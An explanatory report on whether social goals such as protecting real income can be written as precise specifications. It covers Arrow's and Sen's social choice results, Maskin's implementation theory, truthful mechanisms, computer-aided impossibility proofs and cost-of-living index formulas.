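# Testing whether a social objective can be written as a specification to optimise

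## Social objectives, specifications and proofs that none exists

A social objective is a goal for a whole population that nobody has yet said how to measure. One example is "Protect people's real income", where real income means income adjusted for prices, so that it shows the standard of living the money can buy. Governments adopt such goals, contracts refer to them, and developers train software on numbers meant to stand for them. Each use first requires somebody to turn the goal into a specification, meaning a rule, formula or reward precise enough for judging or training a person, an institution or a program. Economists have methods for doing this, as well as proofs that nobody can do it under certain assumptions.

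### What "protect people's real income" leaves open

The phrase leaves at least four questions open: whose income, against which prices, compared with what date, and who bears a loss that nobody can avoid. A current British pledge raises all four. In December 2024 the government promised higher living standards in every part of the country by the end of the parliament. According to *Are living standards improving in every part of the UK?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, the government will judge its progress mainly by real household disposable income per person and GDP per person (the size of the economy divided by the population). It set no numerical target, so both numbers only have to be higher at the end of the parliament. The Resolution Foundation think tank's *Government right to put rising living standards at the heart* (2024) pointed out that the income number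 had risen in every parliament since 1955.

Income per person is an average, so it can rise while many people's incomes fall. If one household's income falls from 20 to 18 and another's rises from 80 to 90, the mean rises from 50 to 54. Britain seems to be a milder case. The Resolution Foundation (2026) found that families in the lower half of the income distribution account for all of the rise in employment over the past thirty years, but their living standards have not grown markedly faster as a result.

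Prices raise a similar problem because households buy different things. The Institute for Government's *Domestic energy bills* notes that rising energy bills hit lower-income households hardest. The Resolution Foundation's *Budget balancing act leaves families braced for tough winter* (2026) gives a 38 per cent increase in bills between 2026 and 2027. If a poorer household spends 10 per cent of its budget on energy and a richer one 4 per cent, that increase adds 3.8 per cent to the first household's costs and about 1.5 per cent to the second's. A single price adjustment for both will be wrong for at least one of them.

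The starting date can decide whether the government has kept its pledge. If income is 100 in one quarter, 101 in the next and 100.5 at the end of the parliament, the government has kept its pledge measured from the first quarter but broken it measured from the second. Full Fact asked the government twice which starting date it was using, got no clear answer, and chose the third quarter of 2024.

When imported energy gets more expensive, the country as a whole has less to spend on other things, and a formula for measuring income does not determine who bears that loss. The British budget of October 2026 offered £100 towards energy bills to households in Council Tax bands A to D, the lower bands of a local property tax that still uses property values from 1991. Around four in five properties in England qualify, but the Resolution Foundation expects about one in eight households in the bottom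 half of the income distribution to miss out because they live in higher-band homes. The figure is one in five in London and the South East, compared with one in twenty in the north of England.

### Proxies, rules and mechanisms

The Council Tax band in that scheme is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the objective. It is a crude proxy, since the foundation estimates that a properly targeted scheme could have given lower-income households twice the support at the same cost. Proxies that look more direct can also mislead. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes a "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats. The owner takes Doritos whenever they are available, and a designer who treats choices as preferences will conclude that the owner prefers them, when habit and availability may explain the whole pattern.

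Three more terms describe what a specification can look like. A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's well-being into one ranking of outcomes, from best to worst. A social choice rule is less detailed and gives only the best outcomes in each possible state of the world, for instance a rebate if gas is expensive and no rebate if gas is cheap. A mechanism is a procedure that turns people's reports or actions into an outcome. The economist Eric Maskin's examples include elections, auctions and building contracts. His *Mechanism Design* (2007) explains that a government that knew the best outcome could simply pass a law requiring it. Governments usually don't know, because the best outcome depends on what people want, and the people who have that information have aims of their own.

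### The value judgement inside a formula

Suppose policy X gives two people well-being of 10 and 30, and policy Y gives them 18 and 20. A social welfare function that adds up well-being ranks X first, 40 to 38. One that counts only the worse-off person's well-being ranks Y first, 18 to 10. Both formulas are exact, and a computer could optimise either.

Whoever picks the sum has decided that 10 more for the second person outweighs 8 less for the first. An intermediate position counts each unit of the first person's well-being *w* times, so Y comes out ahead when 8*w* exceeds 10, that is, when *w* is above 1.25. No further data about the two people can settle whether *w* ought to be 1.2 or 1.3. The sum also has odder consequences. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) observes that a person who gets less enjoyment out of income, say because of a handicap,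 would receive a smaller share under a policy that maximises the total.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

One could try to avoid the judgement by asking people what they want and counting their answers. For example, three voters might be choosing among three policies for protecting real income.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energy rebate | Fuel duty cut | Pension rise |
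| 2 | Fuel duty cut | Pension rise | Energy rebate |
| 3 | Pension rise | Energy rebate | Fuel duty cut |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the rebate to the duty cut, voters 1 and 2 prefer the duty cut to the pension rise, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the pension rise to the rebate. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner. If the first vote is between the rebate and the duty cut, the rebate wins and then loses to the pension rise. Starting with a different pair produces a different winner.

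The French mathematician Condorcet described this cycle in 1785, and it arises easily when people vote on how to divide income. Sen notes that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each cares only about their own slice. With three people, every division loses to some other division, because a proposal to take part of one person's slice and share it between the other two will win by two votes to one.

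In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a cleverer procedure could do better. He considered procedures that take in each person's ranking of the options and return one social ranking. (Arrow called these social welfare functions too, although they start from rankings and not from amounts of well-being.) In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he required five things:

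- The procedure works for any combination of rankings that people might hold. With three people and three options, allowing ties, that is already 2,197 combinations.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- There is no dictator, meaning no person whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
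- As far as preferences matter, the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, and at least two but not infinitely many people, no procedure meets all five.

The last condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the hardest to grasp and the most disputed. The Borda count violates it. With four options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on down. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter now moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A against B. The first voter prefers A, so they have a reason to misreport their ranking in this way. Borda is said to have replied that he meant his scheme for honest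 people. Preventing such manipulation is one argument for the condition. The British economist Ian Little argued against Arrow's approach early on. He accepted that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ranking, but he saw no reason why it should bear any particular relation to the old one.

### Sen's reply: comparing people's well-being

Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, the economist's word for well-being or satisfaction, to another's, so his procedures use no information about how one person's gain compares with someone else's loss. In the example of policies X and Y, this means discarding the figures 10, 30, 18 and 20. We then know only that the first person prefers Y and the second prefers X, which gives no reason to choose one policy over the other.

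Measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately does not remove the impossibility, as Sen proved. Suppose X gives two people 10 and 30, and Y gives them 18 and 20, so X has the higher total. If nobody can compare the two people's scales, an analyst may multiply the first person's figures by ten without changing any fact about her. X then gives 100 and 30, Y gives 180 and 20, and Y has the higher total.

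Even rough comparisons between people help. To apply the rule that looks at the worse-off person, it is enough to know that the first person under X is worse off than either person is under Y, which requires an order but no common unit. Sen showed that allowing such comparisons makes available a fairly small class of consistent rules that meet all of Arrow's other requirements. The comparisons do not have to cover every case. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we cannot put exact figures on anyone's gain or loss. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) calls richer information of this kind the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem.

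The old objection to comparing people's welfare, which the economist Lionel Robbins pressed in the 1930s, is that no one can see into another person's mind. Sen answers, first, that understanding other people at all seems to involve some comparison with ourselves, however imprecise. Second, we need not compare mental states, since we could compare incomes, general-purpose resources, or what Sen calls capabilities, roughly what a person is actually able to do and be. He thinks there are good reasons to prefer something other than reported satisfaction, because people who have long been poor may learn to want little. But somebody then has to decide what to compare, which is a second value judgement besides the choice between the sum and the minimum.

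There are other ways to avoid the impossibility. If an odd number of voters judge the options along a single scale, such as the size of a rebate, and each likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side, majority preferences never cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. Preferences over how to divide income rarely fit this pattern. Voters could also grade the options ("good", "acceptable", "terrible") and rank them by their middle grade, which satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a close variant of the impossibility returns if people mean very different things by the same grade.

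### Seven questions to put to an objective

There appears to be no standard, named procedure for testing whether a social objective can be written as a specification. The questions below come from separate literatures, and the grouping is original to this report.

1. Is the objective coherent? It should rank outcomes without contradicting itself, which "do what the majority prefers" fails to do for the three voters above.
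2. Can anyone measure it? For real income this means finding a price index that tracks the cost of living, and deciding whose cost of living.
3. Can a government keep all its promises at once? Sheltering every household from dearer energy, without new borrowing, higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, may be impossible even if each promise is reasonable alone.
4. Can the authority elicit the information it needs? People may do better by misreporting what they know, as the first voter does in the Borda count, and Maskin found a condition that a social choice rule must meet if any mechanism is to get round this.
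5. Does the specification survive being optimised? A proxy may track the objective well until somebody's pay or training depends on it.
6. Can the chosen formalism express the objective? A designer who may only reward average income has no way to write "no household should end up poorer", however carefully they tune the reward.
7. Does it cover circumstances that nobody foresaw? Economists call an agreement with gaps of this kind an incomplete contract, and a specification can have the same gaps.

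### Failing to find a specification and proving there is none

A "no" to one of these questions can mean that something has not been specified or that it cannot be. The British pledge has no confirmed baseline, but the government could supply one in a sentence. The omission is not evidence that a workable definition of real income is impossible.

Condorcet, Borda and, in the nineteenth century, Charles Dodgson studied voting procedures one at a time, often with discouraging results, but the next procedure might still have been a good one. Arrow instead wrote down what a procedure should do and proved that no procedure does it, so his result also covers procedures that nobody has invented yet. Showing that a specification exists is simpler in principle, since one working example is enough.

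Arrow's proof depends on conditions that he himself described as value judgements. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, take the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that nobody can reasonably insist on all five conditions. The second group seems to have the better case on questions about income, because a finance ministry that aims support at poorer households is already comparing people, and Arrow's framework gives it no way to use that comparison.

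Sen points out that a designer singles out one formula by adding requirements until only one formula meets them all, so a fully specified rule is always one requirement away from an impossibility. Impossibility proofs are therefore less alarming than they look, and the debate should be about whether the requirements are reasonable. In the case of X and Y, the requirement to give up is probably the ban on comparing the two people. Without it, both the sum and the minimum are usable, and somebody still has to choose between them.

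## Choosing an energy source: when a social goal can be implemented

A government that has settled every value judgement may still depend on information from people who gain by hiding it. In his Nobel lecture, Maskin illustrates this problem with an energy authority that must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob, from gas, oil, nuclear power and coal.

The world can be in one of two states. In state 1, Alice and Bob care mostly about the present, and in state 2 they put a lot of weight on the future. Alice wants convenience, so she ranks nuclear power last in state 1 but first in state 2, because she expects technical progress to make it much easier to use. Bob wants safety, so he ranks it first in state 1 but last in state 2, when the disposal of nuclear waste worries him more.

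| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| 2 | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| 3 | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
| 4 | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

The authority wants both consumers, Alice and Bob, to get their first or second choice. Its social choice rule is to choose oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, since no other source achieves this in those states. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

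### Why asking fails and a small game works

The authority could ask both consumers to name the state, choose oil if both say "state 1" and gas if both say "state 2", and toss a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states. Saying "state 2" instead of "state 1" raises the chance of gas from 0 to 50 per cent if Bob says "state 1", and from 50 to 100 per cent if he says "state 2", so she will say "state 2" whatever the truth. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he will always say "state 1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

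Maskin's alternative is a game in which Alice picks Top or Bottom, Bob simultaneously picks Left or Right, and the authority supplies the fuel in the matching cell.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | Oil | Coal |
| Alice: Bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so she picks Top and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, since she prefers nuclear power to oil and gas to coal. Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so he picks Right and the outcome is gas. Each pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium in its state, meaning the only pair from which neither person would gain by switching alone.

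The game works because it includes coal and nuclear power as options, even though the authority never ends up supplying either. Alice and Bob each have the same preference between oil and gas in both states, so a choice between those two fuels cannot reveal the state. Their preferences involving the other fuels do change. For example, Alice prefers oil to nuclear power in state 1 but nuclear power to oil in state 2, and the game makes the outcome depend on this change.

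Economists say a mechanism implements a social choice rule if, in every state, its equilibria produce exactly the outcomes the rule prescribes.

### Maskin monotonicity

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Eric S. Maskin Awarded Nobel Prize in Economics*, Maskin recalls that earlier researchers had examined social goals one at a time to see whether each could be implemented. He wanted a test that would apply to any goal. He presented one in Paris in 1977 but did not publish the paper until 1999.

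The test is a condition called monotonicity, or Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the rule prescribes an outcome in one state, and in a second state that outcome has not fallen relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. The rule must then prescribe it in the second state too. If the outcome has fallen in somebody's ranking, the condition does not apply.

The energy rule passes. It drops oil when we move from state 1 to state 2, but oil has fallen from above coal and nuclear power to below both in Alice's ranking. When we move from state 2 to state 1, the rule drops gas, but gas has fallen below coal and nuclear power in Bob's ranking.

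Maskin then alters the example so that Bob's ranking is the same in both states and Alice's differs only in the order of her last two choices.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas | Gas | Nuclear |
| 2 | Oil | Oil | Oil |
| 3 | Coal | Nuclear | Coal |
| 4 | Nuclear | Coal | Gas |

The new rule prescribes oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. It is not an outlandish rule. A Borda count gives oil six points and nuclear power five in state 1, and six points each in state 2, so a Borda count that settles ties in favour of nuclear power would make the same choices. But oil has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity requires the rule to keep prescribing oil. The rule fails the condition, and Maskin's proof that no mechanism can implement it takes four steps:

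1. Suppose some mechanism did implement the rule. In state 1 it must have an equilibrium that produces oil. Call the two people's choices in that equilibrium *a* for Alice and *b* for Bob.
2. Bob cannot gain by abandoning *b* in state 1. His ranking is the same in state 2, so he cannot gain by abandoning it there either.
3. In state 2 Alice could gain only by switching to a choice that produces gas, the one fuel she ranks above oil. But she also ranks gas above oil in state 1, so she would have gained from the same switch there, and *a* and *b* would not have been an equilibrium.
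4. Therefore *a* and *b* are an equilibrium in state 2 as well, and they produce oil. The rule prescribes nuclear power, so the mechanism does not implement it.

The argument holds however many choices the mechanism offers and however it combines them, so it rules out every mechanism of this kind.

The same reasoning rules out a familiar goal, maximising total well-being. Consider policies X and Y again, with X ahead by 40 to 38, and suppose that they are the only possible outcomes. In a second state, Y gives the first person 30 instead of 18, so Y wins by 50 to 40. The first person prefers Y in both states and the second prefers X in both, so X has not fallen in anyone's ranking. The rule nevertheless stops choosing X, which violates monotonicity. Because only the strength of the first person's preference has changed, even an authority willing to compare people's well-being cannot build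 a mechanism to find out which state it is in.

### Three or more people

Monotonicity is necessary for implementation but not quite sufficient. Maskin proved that it is sufficient when there are at least three people and the rule also satisfies no veto power, which requires the rule to allow any outcome that everyone, except possibly one person, ranks first.

The extra condition is met automatically when there are three or more people, the outcomes are divisions of income, and each person wants the largest share for themselves. No two people then agree on the best division, so the condition never applies. A rule for choosing among these divisions can therefore be implemented if and only if it is monotonic.

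A third person helps because mechanisms rely on penalties for people who depart from the intended behaviour. If Alice and Bob contradict each other, it may be hard to tell which of them departed from it. When two others agree, the odd one out is easier to spot. (Two people can be enough, as the first energy game shows.)

Proofs of this result usually show how to build the mechanism, but the method may be impractical. Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, notes that mechanisms in this literature often eliminate unwanted equilibria with integer games, which economists consider unrealistic. In a typical integer game, everyone names a whole number and whoever names the largest gets their way, so there may be no equilibrium.

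### Asking people for the truth

Asking people to name the state could still work, even though the coin-toss scheme failed. Under the revelation principle, if any mechanism yields the outcomes of a rule, then so does one in which people simply report what they know. The designer works out how each person would have played the original game, given their report, and plays it for them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) credits the principle to Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson.

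In the first energy example, the authority can treat "state 1" as Top from Alice and Left from Bob, and "state 2" as Bottom from Alice and Right from Bob. If they agree, they get oil or gas as before. If Alice says "state 1" and Bob says "state 2", they get coal, and if they say the reverse, they get nuclear power. Both now do best to tell the truth, so the coin-toss scheme failed because it used a coin to settle disagreements.

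The principle guarantees that honesty is one equilibrium, but there may be others. Suppose the authority applies the altered rule by supplying oil if both people say "state 1", nuclear power if both say "state 2", and coal if they disagree. Honesty is then an equilibrium in both states, because both people prefer oil to coal in state 1 and nuclear power to coal in state 2. In state 2, however, they could also both say "state 1" and get oil, and neither would gain by switching alone. Maskin's proof shows that any mechanism for this rule with the right equilibrium in state 1 also has a wrong one in state 2. A designer can therefore use far more rules if the right outcome only has to be possible than if it has to be the only possible outcome.

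Nash equilibrium also assumes that people can predict what others will do. A more cautious designer would want honesty to be each person's best policy whatever anybody else reports, a property called strategyproofness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. If people may hold any strict ranking of the options and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, which always pick one particular person's favourite. As with Arrow's theorem, the result depends on allowing every possible ranking. Suppose instead that people are choosing the size of a rebate, and each person likes a size less the further it is from their favourite. Choosing the middle voter's favourite is then strategyproof, because a voter who wants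 a larger rebate than the middle voter does can change the result only by pretending to want a smaller one, which would reduce the rebate.

### When money can change hands

The authority can also use payments to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose a household values an insulation grant at either £8 or £3, and the authority cannot tell which. If the grant should go to a household only when it values the grant at £8, the authority can charge £5, and the household will buy only if it has the higher value.

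Now suppose the authority wants to help poorer households, and that a poorer household would pay at most £3 for the grant because it has less money, while a richer one would pay up to £8. No price works, because it would have to be £3 or less to attract the poorer household and at least £8 to keep the richer one away. No other scheme of reports and payments can give the grant only to the poorer household either, so the authority has to rely on something it can check, such as income records.

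Jean-Charles Rochet found the general condition in 1987. Fix what everyone else reports, and consider any list of types that one person might have, meaning possible sets of values that this person places on the outcomes. Let *v*₁ be the first type's valuation and *x*₁ the outcome the rule gives to that type, and so on. Payments that make honesty the best policy exist exactly when every such list satisfies

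$$v_1(x_1)+v_2(x_2)+\dots+v_k(x_k)\;\ge\; v_1(x_2)+v_2(x_3)+\dots+v_k(x_1).$$

In words, the total value must never rise when the outcomes move round in a circle, so that each type gets the next type's outcome. This condition is cyclical monotonicity, and *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010) gives an equivalent formula. Giving the grant to the poorer household fails the condition, because the left side is 3 and the right side is 8.

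The condition is necessary because an honest type must not gain by imitating the next one. If we add up this requirement for every type in the circle, each payment appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the inequality above. To show that the condition is also sufficient, *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) uses a network in which each possible report is a point and each link is labelled with the loss from imitating another type. If no circuit has a negative total, the designer can compute suitable payments from the network. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes this construction in terms of shortest paths.

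Checking the types two at a time can miss a failure. Suppose type 1 values type 2's outcome £1 more than its own, type 2 feels the same about type 3's outcome, and type 3 about type 1's. Each type values the remaining outcome £2 less than its own. Every pair passes, because swapping outcomes gains one type £1 and loses the other £2. But for each type to choose its own outcome, type 2's outcome must cost at least £1 more than type 1's, type 3's at least £1 more than type 2's, and type 1's at least £1 more than type 3's, which is impossible.

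Singh and colleagues give a similar test for regulations on AI. Their regulator charges providers an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on test results, so that providers will enter only if they meet the requirement. They prove that this can work exactly when any random mixture of failing providers also fails (together with a technical condition on boundary cases). A checklist can break this rule. If a model must score above 70 per cent for each of two groups of users, a model scoring 90 and 60 fails, as does one scoring 60 and 90. A provider who switches between them at random averages 75 for both groups and passes. But the expected value of a licence to this provider is the average of its values for the two models, so if neither value covers the entry fee, the average doesn't either. Singh and colleagues note that a regulator may therefore be able to enforce each item on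 a list separately but not the whole list.

### Searching for a rule by computer

Proofs like Maskin's take ingenuity, but for some combinations of requirements a computer can do much of the proof. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) describes the method. The researcher fixes a small number of voters and options, so that there are finitely many combinations of ballots and possible rules. Each combination of ballots and outcome gets a yes-or-no variable, which is true if the rule picks that outcome for those ballots.

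The requirements become logical constraints on these variables. One set ensures that the rule picks exactly one outcome for each combination of ballots. Others exclude outcomes that violate a requirement such as fairness. For strategyproofness, the researcher compares every two combinations that differ in one person's ballot and forbids any pair of outcomes that would reward that person for lying. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they give a working rule as a look-up table. If it shows that none exist, this proves that no rule can meet all the requirements for those numbers of voters and options, and the researcher tries to extend the proof to larger numbers by hand.

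Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, used the method to study procedures that merge several people's rankings into one, as a ministry might do with its advisers' rankings of support schemes. He assumed that people prefer a result that disagrees with their own ranking on fewer pairs of options, and he imposed three requirements:

- The procedure treats all voters alike.
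- If everyone prefers one option to another, the merged ranking puts it higher.
- Nobody can bring the result closer to their true ranking by reporting a false one.

With two voters and five options, there are 14,400 combinations of rankings, and the procedure must choose one of 120 rankings for each. The formula had 227,880 variables and more than 59 million constraints, and the solver proved in under a minute that they cannot all be satisfied. It found the same result for four voters and four options. Lederer then showed by hand that the impossibility extends to any even number of voters with five or more options, and to any multiple of four voters with four options.

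A reader may reasonably doubt a proof that nobody can follow. The shortest version that Lederer could extract for two voters and five options is more than 20 pages long and uses the third requirement over 3,000 times. He therefore verified the whole theorem with Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The hand-written steps need checking too. Peters had to add a requirement to his theorem on electing committees after three readers found a gap in a step he had proved by hand.

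Lederer also examined what happens when each requirement is dropped. A procedure that always returns the same ranking meets the first and third requirements, and a dictatorship meets the second and third. The theorem does not cover odd numbers of voters. For four options and three or five voters, the solver found procedures that meet all three requirements. So a ministry with four options and four advisers cannot have such a procedure, but it could if it added a fifth adviser.

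### Ways round a negative answer

Maskin's impossibility concerns mechanisms whose Nash equilibria all produce exactly the right outcome. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that mechanisms with several stages can implement many rules that fail monotonicity, if people also act sensibly at stages they do not expect to reach.

Suppose a builder's work is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both of them know which, but a court cannot tell. They want the price to equal the value, but a rule that sets it that way fails monotonicity. When the value rises from 10 to 14, "the work at a price of 10" does not fall in anyone's ranking, yet it stops being the right outcome. A two-stage contract can still work. The buyer states the value and pays that amount, unless the stated value is 10 and the builder challenges it. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and chooses whether to take the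 work at a price of 13. If the buyer takes it, the builder receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer declines, the fine goes to a third party and the builder must also pay 9.

A buyer who had lied about work worth 14 would take it at 13, so the builder gains by challenging, and the buyer loses 8. An honest buyer would refuse to pay 13 for work worth 10, so the builder has no reason to challenge. The buyer therefore does best to tell the truth and the builder to challenge only a lie, so they never have to use the second stage.

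Philippe Aghion and co-authors showed in 2012 that this can break down if people are even slightly unsure of the facts. Suppose the buyer and the builder each have a small chance of misjudging the value, and buyers always report honestly. A builder who thinks the work is worth 14 and hears "10" will conclude that the buyer has made an honest mistake. Such a buyer would refuse to pay 13, so a challenge would cost the builder 9, and the builder does not challenge. But then a buyer who thinks the work is worth 14 can say "10" and save 4. Aghion and his co-authors also proved that whenever a multi-stage mechanism implements a rule that fails Maskin's monotonicity condition, some arbitrarily small uncertainty gives it a bad equilibrium. The condition is therefore harder to avoid than the 1988 result suggests, since few buyers and builders are perfectly certain about quality.

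Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1992 that, for almost any rule, a mechanism can produce the prescribed outcome with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, given three or more people and mild conditions. The altered energy example suggests why allowing a little chance helps. Suppose the authority aims in state 1 for a lottery with a 97 per cent chance of oil and a 1 per cent chance of each other fuel. Shifting coal's 1 per cent to nuclear power makes the lottery worse for Alice in state 1 but better for her in state 2. The original lottery therefore falls in her ranking in state 2, and monotonicity no longer requires the authority to keep it.

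The mechanism requires people to reason through many rounds of what others will rule out, which may be too much to expect. A government may also dislike even a 1 per cent chance of building the wrong power station, although a small chance of error matters less when it is handing out thousands of separate grants.

### Two goals for the same community

Makihara studies a case in which the answer depends on the choice of goal. An aid programme aims to give its only grant to the person with the highest valuation, who might be the one who needs it most or would use it best. Nobody pays for it. People know their own valuation and those of their neighbours in a network, and everyone benefits somewhat when someone else uses the grant well. The mechanism must be robust, meaning that it must pick the right person whatever people believe about the valuations they cannot see and about one another's beliefs.

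Such a mechanism exists if and only if at least two people know everyone's valuation. The programme can compare their reports, and if each claims to rank above the other, it withholds part of the grant. Makihara sets the shares so that only the one with the higher valuation gains by keeping to that claim. One such person is enough under a weaker standard of robustness, which assumes that people avoid any report that is never better than another and sometimes worse. The programme must then know how much each of the other people benefits when someone else gets the grant.

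The result changes if the programme's goal is the largest total benefit instead. Suppose Carol and Dan know everyone's valuation, but Ann and Ben do not know each other's. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ann values the grant at 10, Ben at 12, Carol at 5 and Dan at 4. When someone else receives it, Ann's benefit is 0.2 times the recipient's valuation, Ben's is 0.8 times, and Carol's and Dan's are 0.5 times each. A grant to Ben produces a total benefit of 12 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 26.4, and a grant to Ann produces 10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 28. Ann should get it, although Ben has the highest valuation. If all four benefited by the same fraction, giving the grant to the person with the highest valuation would also produce the largest total benefit.

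If the reports point to Ben, nobody can be relied on to correct them. Carol and Dan know both valuations, but each of them gets 6 from a grant to Ben and only 5 from a grant to Ann. Ann would object if she knew Ben's valuation, but she may believe it is above 50, in which case her fifth of it would be worth more to her than getting the grant herself. Makihara proves that if even one person does not know everyone's valuation, no robust mechanism can maximise total benefit for every possible set of valuations and fractions. In this community the programme can still find the person with the highest valuation, because Carol and Dan can check each other's reports.

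## Measuring real income: the cost-of-living index

Makihara's aid programme needed information that people could hide. A government that wants to protect real income needs data on prices and purchases, which are much easier to observe. It can calculate real income by dividing money income by a price index. If income rises 6 per cent and the index rises 4 per cent, real income rises about 1.9 per cent, because 1.06 ÷ 1.04 is about 1.019. But the index combines thousands of prices that all change by different amounts, and somebody has to choose the formula for combining them.

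### The Konüs index and its approximations

In 1924 the Russian economist Alexander Konüs proposed a definition that most later work starts from. Write *C*(*u*, *p*) for the least a household must spend to reach living standard *u* at prices *p*. The cost-of-living index between old prices *p*⁰ and new prices *p*¹ is then

$$P_K=\frac{C(u,p^1)}{C(u,p^0)}.$$

Suppose a household eats only beef and chicken, which both cost £1 a unit, and buys 10 units of each for £20 in total. It finds two diets equally good whenever multiplying the two quantities gives the same number. Beef then rises to £4 a unit. Keeping the old diet would cost £50, but 5 units of beef and 20 of chicken are just as good (5 × 20 = 10 × 10) and cost £40. No equally good diet is cheaper, so the Konüs index is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

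A statistician can observe prices and purchases but not which diets the household finds equally good. Two older formulas need only the observable data. The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket *q*⁰ at new and old prices, and the Paasche index does the same for the new basket *q*¹:

$$P_L=\frac{\sum p^1q^0}{\sum p^0q^0},\qquad P_P=\frac{\sum p^1q^1}{\sum p^0q^1}.$$

In the example the Laspeyres index is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5. If the household has £40 to spend and switches to the cheaper diet, the Paasche index is 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6. The economist Erwin Diewert explains the gap in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021). The old basket always provides the old living standard, but a cheaper basket may provide it too, so the Laspeyres index is never below the Konüs index for that standard. Similarly, the Paasche index is never above the Konüs index for the new standard.

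The Fisher index, championed by the American economist Irving Fisher, is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, √(*P*_L × *P*_P). Here it is √(2.5 × 1.6) = 2, which matches the Konüs index exactly. The Fisher and Konüs indexes match for a family of preferences flexible enough to approximate many others. With 100 goods, describing one member of that family takes 5,050 parameters, but a statistician can compute the Fisher index without estimating any of them.

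Economists call the difference between 2.5 and 2 substitution bias. It was one reason a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded in 1996 that the US consumer price index overstated increases in the cost of living.

The Konüs approach assumes that households have consistent preferences and satisfy them as cheaply as they can. Diewert concedes that this is unlikely to describe real behaviour completely, but argues that people generally buy less of something when its price rises. He is more worried about goods that can be stored. A household may buy a year's supply of tinned beans in one week, so a cost-of-living index for very short periods may mean little.

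### Testing the formulas

Statisticians can also set preferences aside and ask what properties a good price index formula should have. This applies Arrow's method to prices, and it soon leads to impossibility results.

The most ambitious approach would give each month a price level, calculated from its prices alone, and a quantity level, calculated from its quantities alone, which multiply to give total spending. Wolfgang Eichhorn proved in 1978 that this is impossible for two or more goods if prices and quantities can take any positive values. *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) gives a short proof. If every price is 1, spending is the sum of the quantities, so the quantity level must be proportional to that sum. Similarly, setting every quantity to 1 shows that the price level must be proportional to the sum of the prices. With two goods, spending would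 then always equal half the product of the two sums. For prices of £1 and £3 and quantities of 3 and 1, that gives £8, but actual spending is £6. If the quantities are swapped, the formula still gives £8, but actual spending is £10.

Most formulas therefore compare two periods. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, list 21 tests for them, including these:

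- **Identity:** if every price is the same in both periods, the index is 1, whatever people buy.
- **Fixed basket:** if people buy the same basket in both periods, the index equals the change in its cost.
- **Units:** switching from kilos to pounds makes no difference.
- **Time reversal:** swapping the two periods turns the index into its reciprocal, so a doubling in one direction is a halving in the other.

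The Laspeyres and Paasche indices both fail the time reversal test. In 1896 the Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson was so upset at how many formulas failed it that he proposed abandoning index numbers. The Fisher index is the only formula that passes all 21 tests.

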